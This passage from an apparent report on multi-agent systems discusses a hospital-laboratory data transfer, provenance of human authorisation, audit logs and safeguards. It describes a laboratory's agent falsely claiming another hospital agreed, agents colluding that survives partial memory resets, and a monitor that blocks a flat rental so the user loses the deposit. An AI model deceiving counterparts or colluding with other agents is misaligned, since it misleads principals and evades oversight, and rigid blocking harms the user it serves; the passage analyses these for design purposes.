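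The original message is worth keeping, even though the filter hid most of it from the hospital's agent, because the hospital may later discover that no other hospital had agreed to the transfer. The hospital could then use the message to prove that the laboratory's agent had claimed otherwise, but it would need other evidence to show that the claim was false.

The hospital may also need to prove that a person authorised the agent. Bhatia and Neuman describe the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which records how each step in a chain of agents traces back to a person's authorisation. The protocol preserves what the person authorised, but not how confident an agent was that a particular action matched it. An agent could send the next company a confidence score, but that company could not check it. Sending the evidence behind the score would expose the sending company's private conversations.

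The transfer record poses the same problem, because a full log could include the 24-month limit and the contractor's leak. Each party could keep its sensitive entries private, put only their hashes in the shared log, and reveal an entry if there is a dispute. The logs would also need access rules and deletion dates, because an intruder could otherwise learn more about the hospital from its negotiation records than from the policy it signed.

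Records for auditors should also stay separate from the agents' memories. In *Sticky Collusion*, clearing both agents' memories ended collusion in every case, but collusion could survive when a fresh copy replaced only one agent. The hospital can clear its own agent's memory but not the laboratory's, and doing so would also erase anything useful its agent had learned.

### When a correct refusal blocks the user's task

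A safeguard can follow its rules and still harm the person it should protect. Bhatia and Neuman give the example of someone whose agent pays a holding deposit on a flat and then exchanges documents with the letting agency's agent. The agency's agent requires a full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly stops the process, and the user loses both the flat and the deposit. A person could have negotiated, or accepted the privacy risk to save the deposit, but the monitor doesn't offer either option.

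The transfer request could go wrong in a similar way if the funding deadline is real and the security officer is on leave. The hospital's program would rightly refuse to sign, and the hospital would lose the project even though the officer might have approved the change. Letting the agent decide after a timeout would avoid this, but it would remove human approval just when the laboratory was applying pressure. Naming a deputy in advance is safer, though it takes more staff time.

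Bhatia and Neuman propose that, before a stop causes an irreversible loss, the system should let the user choose which loss to accept. The user would see a short summary of what the agents have completed, what they have undone, what is pending and what cannot be undone. Audit logs rarely serve this purpose because they are written for investigators who may read them months later.

Bhatia and Neuman also propose attaching a remedy to each permission, so that it travels with the permission to other organisations. The imaging company's permission to open the scans could carry an instruction to revoke access if the agreement fails. Easy remedies might tempt developers to let agents take more risks, so they suggest counting each reversal against the reputation of the agent that caused it. They have not measured whether this temptation exists in practice. Revoking access would work much better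 if the company viewed the scans on the hospital's server than if it had already downloaded copies.
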